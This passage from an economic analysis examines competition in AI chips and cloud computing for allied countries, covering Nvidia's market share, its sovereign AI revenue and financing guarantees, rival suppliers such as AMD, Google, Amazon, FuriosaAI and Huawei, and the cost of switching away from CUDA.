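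Better figures could change that judgement. Few American companies publish detailed European revenue figures, and *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) warns that the AI boom, most of it in the United States, may hide a shift in their European business. Synergy or the Commission could publish local providers' share of AI spending separately. If it were well above 15%, their total share would rise as AI became a larger part of the market. The CMA could also repeat its count of customers who switch. If, a year or two after the EU's ban on switching charges and the new gatekeeper duties take effect, EU customers were switching more often while the UK figure was still below 1%, the European rules would have made a difference.

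Knowing who the local suppliers' customers are would be even more useful. A ministry that is barred from buying American services could switch if a later government relaxed the rule, and Microsoft will pay for space only as long as it needs it. If StackIT or Scaleway began to win AI contracts from manufacturers and retailers that were free to choose Amazon, and kept those contracts at renewal, that would be good evidence of a lasting share.

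## How chip makers compete for allied markets

Allied buyers can choose from more cloud companies than chip makers. A German bank, for example, can rent AI computing from Amazon, CoreWeave or Deutsche Telekom, and all three offer Nvidia chips. Much of the computing power that doesn't come from Nvidia chips belongs to Google and Amazon, which for years offered their own chips only through their own clouds.

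### Who makes the world's AI computing power

According to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's chip sales data, Nvidia accounted for more than 60% of the computing power of all AI chips sold, and Google and Amazon accounted for most of the rest. Google's TPUs provided about a fifth of the total, almost 4 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 20 million at the end of 2025.

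| Maker | Share of computing power | Who has most of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Over 60% | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, governments and others |
| Google | About 20% | Google |
| Amazon, AMD and Huawei together | Under 20% | Amazon itself; Meta and Microsoft; Chinese companies |

These figures are estimates, and most of Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is least sure of its figures for Amazon's Trainium. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are made in far smaller numbers.

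A buyer who wants to own chips could not have bought most of Google's or Amazon's. If $N$, $G$ and $A$ are the shares of Nvidia, Google and Amazon, Nvidia's share of the chips that were actually for sale is

$$\frac{N}{1 - G - A}$$

Nvidia's share is 60%, Google's is 20% and Amazon's is between 5% and 15%, so Nvidia's share excluding Google and Amazon is 80–92%. It is probably even higher in allied countries, because Epoch AI attributes most AMD chips to Meta and Microsoft, and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers. That leaves very few chips other than Nvidia's for buyers such as a Dutch neocloud or the Korean government.

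Google pays much less for computing power than Nvidia's customers do. It spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists $162 billion of revenue from computing products for the year to January 2026. Google therefore spent about 8% as much as Nvidia's customers, though its TPUs have about a third as much computing power as all Nvidia's chips. The comparison is loose because Nvidia's revenue includes other server parts, and the computing power built up over several years while the spending figures cover only one. But about 75% of Nvidia's revenue is gross profit, so it could cut prices substantially if a rival threatened an important contract.

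### National "AI factories"

Nvidia advises governments to treat AI as an economic and security priority, train workers, train models on local data, support domestic AI companies, and build locally owned "AI factories", Nvidia's name for AI data centres (Tarre, 2026, *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*). Some countries do this through a state telecoms company or utility, others through a local cloud provider that serves both public and private customers.

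Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, and its examples don't show that a country needs its own data centres. In France, software from a company called ThinkDeep reportedly cut document searches at the economy ministry from two days to two minutes and saved €2 million for 10,000 employees, or €200 each. The ministry could probably have saved as much by running the same software on rented chips. Sarvam's models for India's 22 official languages, which it built on domestic infrastructure, are a better example, though good training data matters more for them than the location of the chips. Nvidia also argues that locally hosted and operated systems can be subject only to local law, but American export controls apply to its chips wherever they are.

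Nvidia has good reason to want regional operators as customers, because their growth makes it less dependent on Google and Amazon, two of its largest customers, which make competing chips. It usually sells regional operators a complete data centre design, with chips, networking and software, and sometimes buys shares in them. It has invested in Nscale, Nebius and Mistral, all of which buy or rent its chips.

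Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, often personally made the case for national AI factories to heads of government. He resigned on 12 November 2026. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, expects the company to manage without him for now, because its chip designs are planned through 2028 and its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. It is less clear who will decide its direction after that.

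### What Nvidia earns from governments, and where the chips go

Nvidia said on a call in February 2026 that its "sovereign AI" revenue for the previous fiscal year was more than $30 billion, about 15% of its data centre revenue. It named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as the main sources. "Sovereign" is Nvidia's own label, and it may well cover private companies that sell to governments.

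Since early 2026, Nvidia has divided its data centre revenue into hyperscalers and all other customers. Colette Kress, its finance chief, described the second group as a mix of sovereign customers, regional neoclouds and companies with their own data centres (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). That group also includes American neoclouds, so its revenue is an upper limit on sales to allied governments and operators.

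| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Everyone else | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $37.9 billion | $37.4 billion | 50% |
| July 2026 | about $43 billion | about $46 billion | 52% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The April figures come from Nvidia's quarterly filing and the October ones from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The July split is a calculation. Estrada gives $49 billion for hyperscalers and calls it a 13% rise, but a 13% rise from $37.9 billion is $42.8 billion. The lower figure also fits the growth rates in Tunguz's analysis, 13% for hyperscalers and 25% for everyone else. If $42.8 billion is right, hyperscalers bought about 40% more in the October quarter than in the July quarter, and everyone else bought about 3% more. Whichever July figure is right, everyone else's share fell between April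 and October.

Nvidia's revenue by country is a poor guide to where the chips end up. The Nvidia filing sorts customers by headquarters:

| Customer's headquarters | Revenue, quarter to April 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $63.8 billion | 78.1% |
| Taiwan | $12.0 billion | 14.7% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $4.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Everywhere else | $1.3 billion | 1.6% |

The last row includes Europe, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Canada and the Gulf. It totalled $4.3 billion in the year to January 2026, so at least $26 billion of the "sovereign" revenue must have come through customers headquartered in the other three places. Most of these were probably server makers. If Nscale bought servers for a site in Norway, Nvidia's revenue would count as American if the seller was Dell, which is based in Texas, and as Taiwanese if it was Foxconn. Nvidia estimates that 76%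 of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers that year was for end customers in the United States and Europe, but it doesn't give separate figures for each.

Nvidia's older method, which assigned revenue by billing address, was no better at showing where chips go. Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue in the year to January 2025 because many companies pay their invoices there, but it received less than 2% of shipments. Customs records, which Epoch uses, are much better evidence.

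### How Nvidia helps its customers pay

Banks hesitate to lend to a young neocloud that may not find tenants. According to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026), Nvidia reassures lenders by promising to pay for a minimum part of the data centre's capacity. In return, it receives a share of the rental revenue above that minimum. Kress said that Nvidia makes no loans and gets "paid twice", once for the chips and once from the rent.

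Suppose a site would earn $800 million a year if customers rented every chip all the time. Nvidia guarantees half of that, $400 million, and takes 20% of anything above it. If customers rent 70% of the capacity, the site earns $560 million and Nvidia gets $32 million. If they rent only 30%, the site earns $240 million and Nvidia pays the $160 million shortfall. In a glut, many sites would fall short at once, while Nvidia was also selling fewer chips.

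Nvidia had promised relatively little of this support to cloud companies by August 2026. Its guarantees could cost it up to $108.5 billion, but nearly all of that backed one campus in Ohio whose chips OpenAI will lease. Only $3.5 billion backed leases for AI cloud companies worldwide. Nvidia had also invested nearly $50 billion in frontier developers. Tunguz calculates a total of $581 billion for Nvidia's supply commitments, guarantees, leases and $101 billion of shares in AI start-ups and AI cloud companies. He notes that customers were taking 60 days to pay, up from 45. At that quarter's sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of short-term credit.

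Critics call this "circular financing" because some of Nvidia's money comes back to it as sales. Kress replied that the developers have real customers and that chips can go to someone else if one of them needs fewer. Redirecting chips works when a single customer fails, but less well if demand falls everywhere. AMD used a different version of the same idea in October 2025, when it offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if OpenAI installed 6 GW of AMD chips and AMD's share price rose far enough.

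Lenders were already nervous before AI shares fell in autumn 2026. In July, reports of a much larger guarantee for the Ohio campus raised the annual price of insurance against an Nvidia default from 0.4% to 0.82% of the insured debt. The fall in share prices makes it harder for neoclouds to raise money by selling shares. If its cost of capital rose from 12% to 15%, a neocloud would have to pay €350 million a year for €1 billion of chips over four years, 6% more than before, while a hyperscaler with its own cash would be barely affected.

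Start-ups that rent from neoclouds are exposed too. Estrada quotes Kress's figure of more than $400 billion of venture investment in AI in the first half of 2026, about 70% of which goes on computing. If investors put in less, some of those start-ups will rent fewer chips. Nvidia's quarterly figures can't measure the size of the effect because the quarter ended on October 25th. In November, Nvidia still raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%.

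### What the rivals offer

Saudi Arabia's Humain has negotiated with more chip makers than almost any other buyer in the allied regions. It made most of its agreements in 2025, with the first deliveries planned for 2026.

| Supplier | Plan with Humain | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips over three years | The most widely used software |
| AMD | Up to 1 GW by 2030, with Cisco; first 100 MW from 2026 | Chips for training and inference that any operator can install |
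| Qualcomm | 200 MW from 2026 | Inference chips with a large amount of cheaper memory |
| Amazon | Up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh, some Nvidia's and some Trainium | A service that Amazon runs |

Nvidia's 600,000 chips would need about 1.7 GW at the same power per chip as the Emirati allowance. AMD and Qualcomm together would supply chips for 1.2 GW, over a longer period. All these figures are upper limits, and Humain still needs American licences for the chips. AMD also agreed in February 2026 to work with Tata Consultancy Services on up to 200 MW of capacity in India. AMD has a strong position in public supercomputers, including Alice Recoque in France.

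Google's change of policy may be the most important, because it already produces more AI computing power than any company except Nvidia. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs, and has ordered $21 billion of TPU systems directly from Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips. Google has also placed TPUs with Fluidstack, a neocloud that started in Britain. But the known sites for these deals are in the United States. Customers in Europe and Asia mostly rent TPUs in Google's own data centres, so they have another choice of chip, but Google still owns the computing capacity.

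Amazon has kept similar control over Trainium. Since December 2025 it has offered "AI Factories", in which it installs Trainium or Nvidia chips in the customer's building and runs them. This suits a government that wants its data on its own site and will accept an American operator.

Chip designers in allied countries sell very few chips. South Korea's FuriosaAI turned down an $800 million offer from Meta in 2025. It won over LG after a seven-month test in which its inference chip did 2.25 times as much work per watt as the GPUs LG compared it with. FuriosaAI's first production batch, in January 2026, was 4,000 chips. Each has about a quarter of an H100's peak rate, so the batch came to roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's plans for South Korea could amount to more than 600,000 H100-equivalents. Rebellions, the other leading Korean designer, is backed by SK Telecom and uses Samsung's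 factories.

In Japan, Preferred Networks designs its own AI chips, and in 2024 SoftBank bought the British chip designer Graphcore, which had struggled to find customers. In the Netherlands, Axelera won up to €61.6 million from EuroHPC JU to develop an inference chip. Europe's own processor, SiPearl's Rhea, is for general computing, and Germany's JUPITER supercomputer gets its AI performance from Nvidia chips.

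Most of these companies focus on inference, where a customer can test a chip on one model and doesn't need thousands of chips to work as one machine. They all need TSMC or Samsung to make their chips, so buying from them reduces dependence on American designers but not on Asian factories.

### What it costs to leave Nvidia

Programmers usually work in a general tool such as PyTorch, which runs on AMD, Google and Amazon chips as well as Nvidia's, and rarely write directly for a chip. For a popular open model, the chip maker has usually done most of the adaptation already, so a customer may be able to switch chips within days. A developer with its own training code has more to adapt, because it may have written thousands of lines for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to improve each chip's performance.

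Let $C$ be what a buyer would spend on Nvidia chips, $p$ the price of a unit of peak computing, $u$ the fraction of the peak that its software achieves, and $M$ the cost of adapting that software. The letters $r$ and $n$ mark the rival and Nvidia. Switching saves

$$C\left(1 - \frac{p_r/u_r}{p_n/u_n}\right) - M$$

Suppose a rival's chips cost 30% less than Nvidia's for the same peak performance, but the buyer gets only 35% of that peak, compared with 45% on Nvidia's. Each useful calculation is then only 10% cheaper. If adapting the software takes 50 engineers one year at €300,000 each, it costs €15 million, so the buyer breaks even if it would otherwise have spent €150 million on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI can easily spend that much, but a university with €20 million would save €2 million on chips and lose €13 million overall.

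Frontier developers have been the best customers of Nvidia's rivals, partly because they spend enough on chips to justify the engineers needed to adapt their software. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as Nvidia chips. A national cloud may also spend enough, but its tenants are small and each would have to adapt its own software, so the cloud company buys chips that most tenants can already use. Lenders may also prefer Nvidia chips as collateral because they are easier to sell.

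In its filing, Nvidia warns investors that demand for its products could fall if developers run open models on competitors' platforms. In the October quarter, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Allied governments that want a choice of chips have reason to watch whether Hugging Face's software continues to work as well on AMD's and Google's chips as on Nvidia's.

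### Can Huawei sell abroad?

Huawei would be the obvious supplier for a country that the United States refused to supply, but it has very little to sell. Epoch forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, or at most about 2.5% of the world total. Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI capacity, so Huawei's entire output would cover about half of what Europe needs to keep its share, with nothing left for China.

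Chinese companies want those chips, especially now that the November rule will cut off much of the computing they rent abroad. Nvidia isn't meeting that demand either. Washington began licensing small shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China in February, but by its spring filing the company had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would let them in. In November, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in the next quarter.

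Huawei has made only small attempts to export its AI chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan for 3,000 of them, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. Huawei's Korean business said in late 2025 that it would offer its newer chips in South Korea in 2026. As of April 2026, Epoch AI had no evidence of significant sales outside China. Buyers also face a legal risk, since the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls.

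The argument that allies will turn to China if America won't sell is therefore weak for chips in 2026 and probably 2027. A refused ally would more likely wait, rent computing capacity abroad or run Chinese models on the American chips it already has. The argument could strengthen if Huawei solves its memory shortage. Before then, Beijing could choose to supply one favoured country, because China could easily spare ten thousand chips, which would matter a lot to a small government. That would be a diplomatic success for Beijing in one country, but a Polish or Japanese cloud company could not build a business on the hope of getting the same treatment.

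### Who gets chips when they are scarce

In August Huang said that demand was growing much faster than the 70% growth Nvidia could supply. In a shortage, chip makers favour customers who order early, commit for years and have a powered building ready, not simply those who bid the most. Hyperscalers do well on all three. Kerravala reports that they brought Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took. TechPowerUp names CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius among the first to run it.

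Nvidia also competes for parts. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion by July and $390 billion by October. The products it sold in the October quarter cost about $29 billion to make. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years of production, or less if Nvidia speeds up production as planned. Memory or packaging that Nvidia has reserved isn't available to AMD or to smaller rivals such as FuriosaAI.

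Digital Today reports Epoch's estimate that memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components at the end of 2025. To keep the same profit per chip when memory prices rise, a chip maker has to raise its price by $c \times m \times r$, where $c$ is production cost as a share of the selling price, $m$ is memory's share of that cost and $r$ is the rise in memory prices. If memory prices rise by half, Nvidia, with costs of about 25% of its price, needs an increase of about 8%, while a rival with costs of 50% needs about 16%. Expensive memory therefore hurts the cheaper competitors more. An investor cited by Gerut says Nvidia has raised prices by about 15%. South Korea benefits from expensive memory because its companies make most of it.

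Smaller buyers wait longest, but often for reasons other than chip supply. Nvidia says in its filing that data centres, energy and capital could limit its customers, and that companies with less capital may struggle to finance large projects. That is how servers could go unsold in November while Nvidia was still short of supply for its largest customers. An allied operator with power and cash could probably have bought some quickly, but one still waiting for a grid connection or a public budget could not, and might be better off ordering a newer chip later. The EU's gigafactories, for example, are due to open in the year Nvidia plans to release Feynman, two generations after the chips it sold for most of 2026.

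### Signs of a real choice

A government can sign with four suppliers and then install only one supplier's chips, so announcements from Riyadh or Seoul will not show whether buyers have a choice. Epoch could make this clearer by breaking down the chips it labels "Other" by maker and region. AMD, Google and the allied designers together supply almost none of the new computing power going to owners outside the hyperscalers and China, so supplying a fifth of it for a year or two would be a real change.

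The gigafactory contracts are a good opportunity to test this in 2027. EuroHPC JU could publish how many chip makers made serious offers to each consortium, their delivery dates, and the measured cost of running the same models on each maker's chips. A second offer doesn't give a buyer much of a choice if it is 20% cheaper but the chips arrive two years later. Repeat orders would be even better evidence, since a first order may come with a subsidy or a free team of engineers. If LG bought FuriosaAI's next chip in much larger numbers, or Humain expanded its AMD site before its Nvidia one, they would presumably be satisfied with the hardware.

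Nvidia's gross margin is another sign of how much competition it faces, but it is harder to interpret because it also depends on memory costs. Nvidia expects those costs to bring the margin to 72–73% in the next fiscal year. If memory became cheaper and the margin kept falling, competition would be the likely cause. If the margin returned to 75% while regional operators were still buying almost only Nvidia chips, rival chips would mainly be helping them negotiate what appear to be small discounts from Nvidia.
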